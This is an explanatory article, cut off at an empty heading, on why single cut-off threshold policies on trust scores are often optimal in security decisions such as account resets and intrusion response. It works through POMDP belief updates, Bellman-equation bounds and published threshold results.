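# Threshold policies for learned security decisions: when a single cut-off is enough

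## What does a threshold policy decide in a security system?

A threshold policy is a rule that compares a number with a fixed cut-off and takes one action if the number is above it and another if it is below. Security systems use such rules to decide when to reset an account, refuse access to a file or block network traffic. The number is often a trust score, a value from 0 to 1 that measures trust in an account or a device. For example, an account with a score of 0.95 stays open, while an account with a score of 0.30 gets a forced password change. A person or a program has to choose the cut-off between those two scores.

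The choice is hard because the defender does not know whether an attacker is present. An attacker with a stolen password logs in much as the owner would, so the defender has only indirect evidence, such as an odd login time or a warning from monitoring software. Control theorists study repeated decisions of this kind, in which noisy signals give partial information about a hidden condition. In many of their models, the best possible rule is a threshold policy. In those cases, a security system that learns how to respond to attacks can learn just the cut-off, a single number that people can read and adjust, instead of a rule that could take any form.

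### One account, two possible states

*Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy* (Ge, Li and Zhu, 2023) models account takeover. At every time step, an attacker tries to seize a legitimate account, either by tricking people or by exploiting a software flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. The account is either legitimate or compromised, and the attacker knows which, but this state is hidden from the administrator.

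What the administrator does have is an intrusion detection system, software that monitors activity and raises an alert when something looks anomalous. In the baseline settings of Ge and colleagues, an alert fires with probability 0.9 in a step when the account is compromised and with probability 0.1 when it is legitimate. An alert on a legitimate account is a false alarm. Silence on a compromised one is a missed detection. After each signal the administrator either resets the account, which wipes the stored credentials, or leaves it alone, and each combination of state and action has a cost:

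| State of the account | Leave it alone | Reset it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 15 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 0 | 3 |

The loss of 3 represents the delay and disruption of an unnecessary reset, and the loss of 15 represents the damage an attacker does if nobody intervenes. Resetting a compromised account still carries a loss of 10, presumably because the attacker has already done some harm before the reset. The units are arbitrary, so doubling all four numbers would not change any decision.

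The state can also change from step to step. If the administrator does nothing, the attacker takes over a legitimate account with probability 0.05 in each step, and an attacker who already holds the account keeps it with probability 0.8. (Ge and colleagues try takeover probabilities from 0 to 0.7; 0.05 is the average in the least vulnerable of the five groups of systems they sample.) In their model, an attacker keeps the account through a reset with probability 0.2, and takes over a legitimate account during a reset with probability 0.1. Setting both of these to 0.1 simplifies the arithmetic, since trust after a reset is then 0.9 whatever the state was.

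Finally, costs count for less the later they occur. With a discount factor of 0.86, a cost one step ahead counts for 86 per cent of the same cost today, and a cost five steps ahead for a little under half. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the administrator might be in, and the best policy has the lowest expected sum of discounted costs.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible signals, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, the probabilities of each signal in each state, the costs and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the account reached that state. "Partially observable" means that the decision maker sees the signals but never the state.

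### From alerts to a trust score

The right input for the policy is not obvious. The latest alert alone is not enough, because if the detector is wrong one time in ten, its earlier output is needed to interpret that alert. The full record of alerts and resets contains all the available information, but it grows with each step, and a rule that covers every possible record soon becomes unmanageable.

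The standard solution is to base decisions on the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) presents the belief as a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Two administrators with the same belief face the same problem and can act in the same way, even if their histories differ. When there are only two states, the belief can be written as one number because the two probabilities add up to 1.

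Ge and colleagues define the trust score as the probability that an account is legitimate. *Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023) likewise defines the trust score of any entity in a network as the probability that it is not adversarial. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender instead computes an intrusion probability from alerts and login attempts and acts once it rises above a cut-off. In a model with two states, the intrusion probability is one minus the trust score, so acting when the intrusion probability is high is the same as acting when the trust score is low.

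*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes updating the score at each step as a prediction followed by a correction. Suppose the trust score is 0.90 and the administrator leaves the account alone.

Prediction adjusts the score for what may have happened since the last update. The account was legitimate with probability 0.90, and a legitimate account stays legitimate with probability 0.95. It was compromised with probability 0.10, and an attacker loses a compromised account with probability 0.20. The new score is therefore 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875, slightly lower even before any signal arrives. Without signals or resets, the score would keep falling toward 0.80, where takeovers and recoveries balance.

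Correction then applies Bayes' rule, which weights each state by how well it accounts for the signal. An alert can come about in two ways:

- the account is legitimate and the alert is false: 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875
- the account is compromised and the alert is right: 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125

Together these give an alert probability of 0.20, of which the legitimate case contributes 0.0875. After an alert, the trust score is therefore 0.0875 / 0.20, or about 0.44. If no alert fires, it is 0.7875 / 0.80, or about 0.98.

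At a trust score of 0.875, 44 per cent of alerts are false, even though the detector catches nine takeovers in ten. Most accounts with this score are legitimate, so wrongly flagging one tenth of them produces nearly as many false alerts as real ones.

The trust score after an alert also depends on what happened before it. If the administrator ignores a first alert and a second one follows, trust falls to 0.11. If the first step was quiet and the alert comes in the second, trust is still 0.63. A cut-off at, for example, 0.5 distinguishes these two cases, while a rule that resets the account after every alert treats them alike.

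At a trust score of 0.44, leaving the account alone has an expected cost in this step of about 8.4 (15 times the probability of compromise), against about 6.9 for a reset. At 0.98, leaving it alone costs about 0.2 and a reset 3.1. Based on immediate costs alone, the alert therefore justifies a reset. But the choice also affects later steps. A reset brings trust back to 0.9, while an account left at 0.44 drifts only to 0.53 before its next signal. A full comparison has to follow both branches through all the signals and decisions that might come later.

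### Cut-offs in practice

Few organisations run a system as simple as this model, but many compare a score with a cut-off. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. Under zero trust, a system does not trust a user or device merely because it is inside the organisation's network. Every request for a resource goes to a policy engine, which uses what NIST calls a trust algorithm to decide whether to grant, deny or revoke access.

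NIST distinguishes two kinds of algorithm for deciding whether to grant access to a resource. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource, such as having a valid certificate and an up-to-date operating system. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from many data sources, using weights the organisation chooses, and grants access if the level exceeds the threshold for that resource. Otherwise, it denies the request or reduces the privileges, for example by allowing the user to read a file but not change it.

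Under a score, strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on another, whereas under a list of criteria a single failed condition is enough to deny access. *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employee, Alice, who wants to open her company's code repository. In the paper's simplest scheme, a correct password adds 5 points to her total, other attributes such as her usual working hours add points of their own, and she gets in if the total exceeds the threshold. She can still get in at an unusual hour if her other attributes earn enough points.

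Real systems combine vetoes with score thresholds. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for military networks in which AI agents assess each request. If any agent that checks identity, certificates or active threats refuses the request, that refusal is final. Otherwise, the system averages the agents' trust scores, giving more weight to the more confident agents, and compares the average with a cut-off of 0.70 in a less sensitive zone or 0.85 in a more sensitive one. It repeats the comparison during the session, every ten minutes in the paper's worked example, and withdraws access if the score has dropped below the cut-off.

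NIST also separates singular algorithms, which evaluate each request separately, from contextual ones, which also consider the subject's recent history. Its example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and then opens more than 100. Each request is legitimate on its own, so a singular algorithm may not detect the change. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them. The belief in the account example is contextual because each update starts from the previous score.

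Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a widely available commercial product, comes close to that example. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, it calculates a user risk score based on the probability that an attacker has compromised the user, and administrators can set the risk level that triggers a secure password change or a block. The cut-off is coarse because administrators choose among low, medium and high risk instead of setting a decimal. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends intervening when user risk is high, and asking for a second proof of identity when a sign-in carries medium or high risk. It also notes that acting only on high risk interrupts fewer people but may let an attacker keep using a compromised identity.

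A system with more than two possible responses needs more than one cut-off. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed architecture for banks, uses a multi-threshold policy with two cut-offs on one risk score. The system allows transactions that score below the lower cut-off, asks for further authentication for those between the two, and blocks or escalates those above the upper one. The paper's experiments cover only a single cut-off between two outcomes.

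Bradatsch and colleagues found that much of the literature either leaves the threshold undefined or fixes it without explanation. Their own proposal raises it with the sensitivity of the data and the current threat level. NIST expects an initial tuning phase in which administrators adjust weights or criteria because the system turns away people it should admit. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse (2025), in *TrustZero*, note that requiring too much trust gets in the way of work, while requiring too little weakens security. Sandjaja, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Zero-Trust Distributed Networks*, add that one user can clear the threshold in one company's network and fail it in two others, which becomes a weakness if the three share data centres.

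A POMDP offers a principled way to derive a cut-off from costs and probabilities. However, somebody has to supply those costs and probabilities, and the score has to be a probability. Alice's points are not probabilities, so an administrator can't tell from a total of 5 or 12 how often accounts with that total turn out to be compromised.

### Score, cut-off or whole policy

When a vendor or a researcher describes a security system as one that learns, the learning can sit in three different places.

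It can produce the score. Microsoft's service analyses hundreds of signals to estimate the risk of a sign-in, and in the design of Roy and colleagues language models supply the trust scores, while the comparison with 0.70 or 0.85 is ordinary arithmetic with figures fixed in advance. In the account example nobody learns the score at all: Bayes' rule delivers it from known probabilities. (A score from machine learning brings problems of its own, above all whether it behaves like a probability.)

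An algorithm can instead learn the cut-off. Ge and colleagues take the belief as given and search between 0 and 1 for the cut-off with the lowest long-run cost. Their algorithm simulates the defence with cut-offs slightly above and below the current one, uses the difference in cost to estimate which direction lowers it, and moves the cut-off that way.

A system can also learn the whole policy, with no cut-off built in. Roy and colleagues survey access control of this sort, including a neural network that maps data about users and resources directly to a decision, and systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. They object that these learned decisions come without reasons an auditor could follow. Still, avoiding hand-written rules is a real advantage. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis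 on automated defence, Hammar (2024) describes having experts configure response rules as slow and prone to error.

A learned cut-off sits between a hand-written rule and an unrestricted policy, because people fix the form of the rule and the machine finds the value. Fixing the form also avoids some hard computation. *Belief-State Engine* notes that finding an exactly optimal policy for a general POMDP is intractable over a limited number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited number, so no algorithm can solve every unlimited case. But fixing the form is safe only if the best policy has that form. Ge and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Ge and Zhu, which guarantees this for each attack scenario under certain assumptions. Without such a guarantee, even the best cut-off may be worse than a policy of another form.

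## Why is a single cut-off often optimal?

One cut-off can be enough because, as trust in an account rises, a reset saves less on average and disrupts the owner more often. Proving this takes only simple arithmetic for a single decision, but more care when the decision repeats, because each choice affects the trust score the administrator will face later.

### One decision

Let x be the trust score after the latest signal. With the costs of the account example, the expected cost of leaving the account alone is 15(1 − x), and the expected cost of a reset is 10(1 − x) + 3x, or 10 − 7x. Both are straight lines in x. The reset's expected cost is lower by 5 at zero trust and higher by 3 at full trust. The lines cross where 15 − 15x = 10 − 7x, which gives x = 0.625. The administrator should reset the account below that score and leave it alone above it.

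The cut-off depends only on how much a reset saves on a compromised account and how much it wastes on a legitimate one. Here the saving is 5 and the waste is 3, and the cut-off is the saving divided by the sum of the two, 5/8. It would rise to 5/6, or about 0.83, if a needless reset wasted only 1, and fall to 0.25 if a needless reset wasted 15.

When a single decision has two possible actions and two hidden states, the expected loss from each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of the states. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the decision never needs more than one cut-off, whatever the losses are.

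### Repeated decisions

The standard tool for repeated decisions is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It says that the lowest achievable long-run cost from any position is the cost of the better action now plus the discounted cost of acting as well as possible from the next step on. Let V(x) be that lowest cost at trust score x. For the account, V(x) is the smaller of two amounts:

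- reset: 10 − 7x + 0.86 × G(0.9)
- leave alone: 15(1 − x) + 0.86 × G(0.20 + 0.75x)

The numbers in the brackets after G are the trust scores at the next step, before its signal arrives. After a reset, that score is always 0.9. If the administrator does nothing, it is 0.95x + 0.20(1 − x), or 0.20 + 0.75x. G(p) is the expected value of V once the next signal has moved the score up or down from p:

G(p) = P(alert) × V(score after an alert) + P(no alert) × V(score after no alert)

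V appears on both sides of the equation, so we can't read its value off directly. The usual method is to solve the problem with one step left, use that solution to solve it with two steps left, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.86 and no cost above 15, everything after the fiftieth step adds less than 0.06 to the total, so the calculation converges quickly.

The form of the best policy follows from the shape of V, and finding that shape does not require solving the equation.

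### Why the lowest cost is concave in trust

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. V is concave because it is the minimum of a set of straight lines, one for each plan. A plan fixes an action for now and an action for every sequence of signals that might follow, so it has one expected cost if the account is legitimate at the start and another if it is compromised. At trust score x, the plan's expected cost is x times the first number plus (1 − x) times the second, which is a straight line. At each score, the administrator picks the plan with the lowest expected cost, so V follows the lowest line and can only bend downwards.

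Each plan gives one line, and the number of plans grows quickly. With two actions and two signals, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Most of them do not give the lowest cost at any score. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial by the engineer Vikram Krishnamurthy, credits Edward Sondik with first showing that the lowest cost over a limited number of steps is the minimum of a finite set of straight lines. The tutorial proves this by working backwards from the last step. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the signal, and the expectation in G multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel and straight lines stay straight. For an unlimited number of steps, V is the limit of concave functions, so it is also concave.

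The concavity of V also has an intuitive explanation. Suppose trust is 0.5 and the administrator then learns the true state. The expected cost becomes the average of V(0) and V(1), because the two states are equally likely. Knowing more can't make the best policy worse, so V(0.5) must be at least that average, as concavity requires at that point. Maximising rewards instead of minimising costs makes the function convex, as in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022).

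V also falls as trust rises. If this holds for the next step, a higher score before the signal raises the score after either signal and makes the good signal (no alert) more likely, so G falls with trust. The immediate cost of each action falls too, and a higher score now never means a lower score at the next step. Both amounts in the Bellman equation therefore fall, and so does the smaller of them. The induction starts after the final step, where all costs are zero.

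Models with more than two hidden states need extra conditions for a single cut-off to be optimal. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) lists these conditions and notes that, with two states, they reduce to those for a problem where the decision maker sees the state directly.

### From the shape to the cut-off

In the Bellman equation, the long-run cost of a reset is a straight line in x: 10 − 7x plus a constant, since every reset leads to the same score of 0.9. The long-run cost of leaving the account alone is a straight line plus a concave function of x, so it is concave.

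The extra cost of leaving the account alone is concave in trust, because subtracting a straight line from a concave function leaves a concave function. Once a concave function has risen above zero and fallen back below it, it cannot rise above zero again, so the scores at which a reset is best form a single interval.

That interval starts at zero because, when the account is certainly compromised, a reset costs 5 less now and leads to a higher score at the next step (0.9 instead of 0.2), which lowers later costs. It ends before 1 because, at full trust, a reset costs 3 more and leads to a slightly lower score (0.9 instead of 0.95). Resetting only when the score is in this interval is therefore a threshold policy, with the cut-off at the interval's upper end.

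The same reasoning applies to a much older problem, machine replacement, in which an operator sees only the quality of a machine's products and must decide when to replace the machine because it may have worn out. The new machine's condition doesn't depend on the old one's, so the cost of replacement is linear in the belief, like the cost of a reset.

The argument that the cost of a reset is a straight line relies on a simplification in the running example. With the original reset probabilities of Ge and colleagues, the score after a reset is 0.8 + 0.1x, which still depends a little on the past. The cost is still a straight line in this case, because the score after a reset is always between 0.8 and 0.9, and the same plan has the lowest cost over that whole range. In general, a reset that leaves more of the past intact could bend the line.

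### Where the cut-off lies

The shape of V proves that a cut-off exists but not where it is. We can estimate its location roughly by finding when a reset raises the next step's score. This happens if 0.9 is greater than 0.20 + 0.75x, that is, if x is below about 0.933.

Below a score of 0.625, a reset is better both now and for the future. Above 0.933, leaving the account alone is better on both counts. Between these scores, a reset is worse now but makes the account safer later, so the long-run cut-off must lie in this range.

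Similar bounds exist for problems other than the account example. *Some Monotonicity Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Lovejoy, 1987) gives conditions under which an easily calculated function bounds the best policy from below. *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs* (Krishnamurthy and Pareek, 2014) relaxes those conditions and bounds the best policy from both sides, using short-sighted policies based only on suitably adjusted immediate costs. Where the two bounds agree, the best action is known without solving the Bellman equation.

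To narrow the range for the account, suppose that exactly two decisions remain. In the last one, only immediate costs matter, so the cut-off there is 0.625. Let p be the score just before the last signal. If p is between 0.156 and 0.9375, an alert takes the score below 0.625 and silence leaves it above, so the administrator resets after an alert and otherwise does nothing. The expected cost of that last step is:

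- for a compromised account: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5
- for a legitimate account: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3

A reset now makes p equal to 0.9, so the last step costs 0.1 × 10.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.32. Leaving the account alone makes p equal to 0.20 + 0.75x, and the last step then costs 8.46 − 7.65x. Discounting these amounts by 0.86 and adding today's costs gives the totals:

- reset: 11.14 − 7x
- leave alone: 22.28 − 21.58x

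They are equal at x = 11.14 / 14.58, or about 0.764. (For x above 0.983, even an alert at the last step would not justify a reset, so the second formula changes slightly, but leaving the account alone is clearly better there anyway.)

Looking one step ahead raises the cut-off from 0.625 to 0.764. At 0.625 the two actions are equally good in the current step, but a reset leads to a score of 0.9, while doing nothing leads to about 0.67. Resetting is the better choice because the safer account has a benefit at the next step. The administrator should therefore accept some extra disruption today, as long as it does not outweigh that later benefit.

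A third step raises the cut-off only to 0.772, and in this example the unlimited problem gives the same figure to three decimals. It is possible to check this by hand. Suppose that from the next step on the administrator resets after every alert and otherwise does nothing. Let L be the long-run cost, just before a signal, of an account that is legitimate, and C the cost of one that is compromised. Just after a reset, the expected long-run cost is R = 0.9L + 0.1C. The other two costs satisfy:

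L = 0.1 × (3 + 0.86R) + 0.9 × 0.86 × (0.95L + 0.05C)

C = 0.9 × (10 + 0.86R) + 0.1 × (15 + 0.86 × (0.20L + 0.80C))

The solution is L = 5.97, C = 17.29 and R = 7.10. With these values, the Bellman equation gives 16.11 − 7x for a reset now and 27.92 − 22.30x for leaving the account alone, and the lines cross at x = 0.772. The assumption about later behaviour also holds, because once the administrator follows this cut-off, every later alert takes the score below 0.772 and every quiet step leaves it above.

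All these cut-offs fit one formula. Let K be the discounted amount by which the next step is cheaper for a legitimate account than for a compromised one. A reset costs 8x − 5 more than doing nothing today, and it raises the next score by 0.7 − 0.75x. Setting today's extra cost equal to K times that increase gives:

cut-off = (5 + 0.7K) / (8 + 0.75K)

When K = 0, the future does not matter and the cut-off is 0.625. As K grows without limit, the cut-off approaches 0.933. K is 8.77 in the two-step problem and 9.73 in the unlimited problem, where L and C differ by 11.3 before discounting. The future therefore matters a good deal here.

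The difference affects decisions. In the earlier example of a quiet first step followed by an alert, the trust score was 0.63 (0.628 before rounding). Doing nothing has a slightly lower immediate cost than a reset (5.58 against 5.60), but a higher long-run cost (13.9 against 11.7). An administrator who always used 0.625 as the cut-off would ignore many alerts of this kind. The expected cost from the moment after a reset would then be 8.4, about 18 per cent more than the 7.1 under the best policy.

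### When the advantage of acting changes steadily

Concavity is useful when one of the actions wipes out the past or ends the problem. Another line of argument looks directly at the difference between the long-run costs of the two actions. For the account, the extra cost of doing nothing is:

5 − 8x + 0.86 × (G(0.20 + 0.75x) − G(0.9))

As trust rises, 5 − 8x falls, and so does G(0.20 + 0.75x). The extra cost therefore keeps falling, from a positive number at zero trust to a negative one at full trust, so it can equal zero at only one level of trust. Here the argument relies only on G falling with trust, not on concavity.

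This property is called submodularity. Suppose that both the states and the actions have a natural order. In the account example, compromised ranks below legitimate, and resetting the account ranks below leaving it alone. A cost function is submodular if the extra cost of moving to the next higher action does not grow as the state gets higher. Donald Topkis proved that the lowest-cost action then never moves down as the state moves up. With two actions, if the higher one is worth taking in some state, its extra cost there is zero or less, so it is also zero or less in every higher state. A rule that chooses between two actions and never moves back down as the state rises is a threshold policy. With several ordered actions, the same theorem gives several ordered cut-offs.

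Krishnamurthy's tutorial gives four conditions that guarantee submodularity of the long-run cost when the decision maker can see the state. Ge and colleagues' original settings with a takeover probability of 0.05 meet them all:

- Each action costs less in the better state.
- Under each action, the better state now makes the better state more likely at the next step.
- The extra immediate cost of doing nothing falls as the state improves, from 5 to −3.
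- A reset does more for the next state of a compromised account than for that of a legitimate one. It raises the chance that a compromised account is legitimate at the next step from 0.20 to 0.80, but lowers that chance for a legitimate account from 0.95 to 0.90.

The last condition explains why Ge and colleagues stop at a takeover probability of 0.7. At that value, a legitimate account stays legitimate with probability 0.3 if left alone and 0.9 if reset. This improvement of 0.6 is the same as for a compromised account. At a higher takeover probability, a reset would increase the chance of being legitimate at the next step more for legitimate accounts than for compromised ones, so a higher trust score would no longer be a clear reason to leave the account alone.

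A hidden state makes the proof harder because it must order beliefs instead of states. With two states, one belief is higher than another if it gives the better state a higher probability. *Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, an older paper in *Operations Research* with almost the same title as Krishnamurthy's tutorial, covers this case. It gives conditions under which the best achievable reward and the best action each move in one direction as the belief rises, provided that the actions, like a reset, mainly improve the system instead of inspecting it. The paper also describes the difficulties that arise with three or more states.

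With more than two states, two beliefs may have no obvious order, since one can put more weight on both the best state and the worst. Lovejoy used the monotone likelihood ratio order, in which one belief is higher than another if the ratio of its probabilities to the other's rises steadily from the worst state to the best. Under his conditions, the best achievable value is monotone in this order, and so is the best policy in a simple machine replacement problem. In *Monotonicity properties for two-action partially observable Markov decision processes*, Miehling and Teneketzis (2020) extended the approach to problems where the states and signals are also only partially ordered.

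These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the best policy can still be monotone when they fail. The tutorial gives an example from wireless communication, where a transmitter has to decide when to send the packets in its buffer. The model does not meet the standard conditions, but a more elaborate proof shows that the best policy is monotone.

### Wald's test and Shiryaev's rule

The idea is older than POMDPs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for deciding between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. The test adds up the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the observation than the other. It continues until the sum crosses an upper limit, where it accepts one hypothesis, or a lower limit, where it accepts the other. In 1948 Wald and Jacob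 Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

Suppose an attacker is equally likely to have held an account all along or never to have touched it. With the detector from the example, each alert multiplies the odds of compromise by nine, and each quiet step divides them by nine. An administrator who accepts an error rate of at most 2 per cent either way can stop once alerts outnumber quiet steps by two, or the reverse, because the odds are then 81 to 1 for or against compromise. This takes about 2.4 signals on average. A test with a fixed number of signals would need five to be equally reliable.

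This test has two cut-offs on the belief because it has three options: declare the account safe, declare it compromised, or wait for more evidence. The loss from each declaration is linear in the belief, while the loss from waiting is concave. By the same reasoning as before, each declaration is best on an interval at its own end of the scale, and waiting is best in between.

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev studied a problem closer to intrusion detection. The pattern of observations changes at an unknown moment, and the observer wants to raise the alarm soon after the change but seldom before it. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes his result. If the change has the same chance of happening at each step until it happens, the exactly optimal rule is to raise the alarm once the probability that it has happened reaches a threshold. *On the Informativeness of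 Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) states the same rule in terms of the probability that no change has happened, which corresponds directly to a trust score.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives three equivalent versions of the rule, which use different statistics. Applying the same strictly increasing transformation to both a score and its cut-off leaves the decisions unchanged. For the account, resetting below a trust score of 0.772 is the same as resetting when the odds of legitimacy are below about 3.4 to 1.

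In Shiryaev's problem, an alarm ends the process, so the cost of raising it is linear in the belief and the concavity argument applies. *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2020) uses that argument for a more general model, in which hidden states also evolve before and after the change. The lowest cost is concave, so the set of beliefs at which stopping is best is convex. In this model, that set reduces to an interval on a single probability.

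Looking ahead favours acting sooner in the account example, but not in every problem. The administrator still gets a new signal after a reset, whereas an alarm in Shiryaev's problem is final. Waiting to raise the alarm brings another observation, which can outweigh the harm from the delay, so a far-sighted observer may need stronger evidence than a short-sighted one.

### What the theorems leave open

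By these theorems, at least one optimal policy is a threshold policy, though other policies may do equally well. For a single defensive action, for instance, Hammar and Stadler show that some optimal policy acts once the intrusion probability reaches a certain value between 0 and 1. At that value, acting and not acting are equally good.

The cut-off can also move within a range of scores that never occur without changing any decision. In the account example, if an administrator resets after every alert, then after the first reset the score is always between 0.50 and 0.66 following an alert and above 0.98 following a quiet step. Every cut-off between 0.66 and 0.98 leads to the same decisions from then on, so the calculated value of 0.772 matters only if the account starts with an unusual score. The best policy in this example is therefore to reset after every alert. With a less reliable detector,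 an alert after a long quiet period could leave the score above the cut-off, and the decision would then depend on the history of signals.

The theorems also do not give the value of the cut-off, which depends on every cost and probability in the model. If the takeover probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the cut-off in the two-step problem rises from 0.764 to 0.813. If instead an attacker who holds the account keeps it with probability 0.9 rather than 0.8, the cut-off rises to 0.778. Ge and colleagues' simulations of the long-run problem showed the same pattern, as the best cut-off rose with both the system's vulnerability and the attacker's stealth.

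Even a rule as simple as Shiryaev's usually needs a computer to set its threshold. Waiting until the probability of a change is at least 0.95 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent. But the probability of a change usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, so 0.95 is stricter than necessary. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* notes that the threshold that meets the limit exactly can usually be found only numerically. Hammar and Stadler prove that cut-offs exist for their model, then estimate them by running thousands of simulated steps of attack and defence.

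## Which security problems have been shown to have this form?

Researchers have proved threshold results for resetting an account, for taking successive actions against an intrusion and for recovering compromised servers. A fourth result comes from the study of maintenance, but it also fits servers that nobody monitors between reinstallations. The proofs rely mostly on the arguments in the previous section. They differ in what the rule compares with a cut-off and in how many cut-offs it needs:

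| Problem | What the rule compares | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting an account | trust score | one |
| Taking several actions against an intrusion | intrusion probability | one for each action |
| Recovering a server before a deadline | intrusion probability | one for each step before the deadline |
| Restarting an unmonitored system | time since the last restart | one for each state last observed |

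### Resetting an account

The account model of the earlier sections goes back to Ge and Zhu (2022), in *Trust Threshold Policy for Explainable and Adaptive Zero-Trust Defense in Enterprise Networks*. They show that resetting the account below a fixed trust score is optimal under mild conditions. Ge and colleagues restate the requirement on the attacker as a limit on the takeover probability. Let u be the probability that the attacker takes over a legitimate account in a step when the administrator does nothing, and a the probability that an attacker who already holds the account keeps it. Let u′ and a′ be the same two probabilities in a step with a reset. The requirement is:

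u ≤ a and u ≤ a − a′ + u′

Both inequalities correspond to conditions from the previous section. The first, u ≤ a, means that trust persists when the administrator does nothing. An attacker who usually abandons an account after one step and takes a fresh one could violate this, because a low score would then be a sign that the account will soon be safe.

The second condition can be written as u − u′ ≤ a − a′. It means that a reset must lower the risk of compromise at the next step at least as much when trust is low as when it is high.

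With the baseline reset probabilities, this is the 0.7 limit on the takeover probability from the previous section. It also limits how easily the attacker may lose an account. When Ge and colleagues fix the takeover probability at 0.5 and vary the attacker's stealth, they consider only attackers who keep an account with probability at least 0.6. At 0.6, a reset lowers the risk by 0.4 for both kinds of account.

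These conditions are sufficient, but a threshold policy can be optimal without them. In the baseline settings, once the takeover probability u exceeds about 0.56, the best policy is to reset at every score. To check this, suppose the administrator always resets. A compromised account then costs 7 more than a legitimate one at the current step, and 7.66 more once later steps are included. For an account that is certainly legitimate, doing nothing saves 3 now but raises the risk of compromise at the next step from 0.1 to u. The extra risk costs 0.86 × 7.66 × (u − 0.1), which exceeds the saving when u is above 0.556. For an account that is certainly compromised, a reset is better both now and later. These costs are linear in the trust score, so a reset is also better at every score in between.

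Between 0.56 and 0.7, the theorem applies, but the cut-off is at the top of the scale, so the score does not affect the decision. Above 0.7, the theorem no longer applies, but the same policy is still the best.

The 2023 paper gives the indices of its cost function in two different orders, which matters to anyone reusing its numbers. The formal definition puts the state first and the action second. In that order, as in the table in the opening section, leaving a compromised account alone costs 15 and resetting a legitimate one costs 3. The explanatory text puts the action first, which would swap those two figures. A reset would then cost 7 more than doing nothing on a compromised account and 15 more on a legitimate one. The later benefit of a reset would be less than 5 for any takeover probability up to 0.7, so the administrator would never reset. Since Ge and colleagues find that the best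 cut-off rises with the system's vulnerability, they must have used the state-first order.

### Several actions against one intrusion

Hammar and Stadler consider a defender who has a fixed number of defensive actions, L, and must use them in a fixed order, so the only decision is when to take the next one. In their test network, L is three. The defender can revoke all user certificates, then drop traffic from addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, and finally block the gateway, which stops the attacker but also shuts out every client.

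An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 in each step and continues until the defender has taken all L actions. The defender sees only the numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, not whether an intrusion has started. For each step of waiting, the defender receives a reward of 1 for keeping the service running, minus 10/L if an intrusion is under way. For each action, the defender receives 50/(4l) during an intrusion, where l is the number of actions left including this one, and nothing otherwise. The attacker follows a fixed script, so he does not react to the defender.

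Their theorem has three parts:

- If it is optimal to act at some intrusion probability with a given number of actions left, it is also optimal at that probability with more actions left.
- If there is only one action, some optimal policy takes it once the intrusion probability reaches a single cut-off.
- If there are several actions and the signals satisfy a condition called TP2, each action has its own cut-off. The cut-offs never fall from one action to the next.

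When there is only one action and it ends the problem, the concavity argument from the previous section is enough to prove the theorem, without any condition on the signals.

When the defender has several actions, it revokes certificates at a fairly low intrusion probability and blocks the gateway only at a high one. A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose that stopping the attacker takes two actions and that the defender will learn the true state from the next step onwards. In the paper the defender never learns it, so the exact cut-offs there are different. If there is no intrusion, taking the last action loses 112.5, which is about 100 for further steps of service plus the 12.5 that the action would have earned once an intrusion came. Taking the first action loses only 7.25, which is 1 for a step of service plus the 6.25 that the action would have earned later. If there is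 an intrusion, taking either action now instead of one step later saves 4. The cut-off is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the saving, so it is about 0.64 for the first action and 0.97 for the last.

The order of the cut-offs depends entirely on rewards in later steps. If the defender considered only the current step's rewards, the cut-offs would be 0.09 for the first action and 0.06 for the last, because the last action earns more.

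This exposes a gap in the printed proof, which uses induction on the number of steps ahead. The base case sets the advantage of acting to zero for any number of actions left. Under the paper's reward formula, that advantage isn't zero, and it is smaller when more actions are left, which is the wrong direction for the induction. The older proofs that Hammar and Stadler adapt avoid this problem because they assume rewards that do not depend on the number of actions left. The rough calculation suggests that the order of the cut-offs is right for the paper's rewards, but the printed proof does not fully establish it.

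### What the condition on signals means

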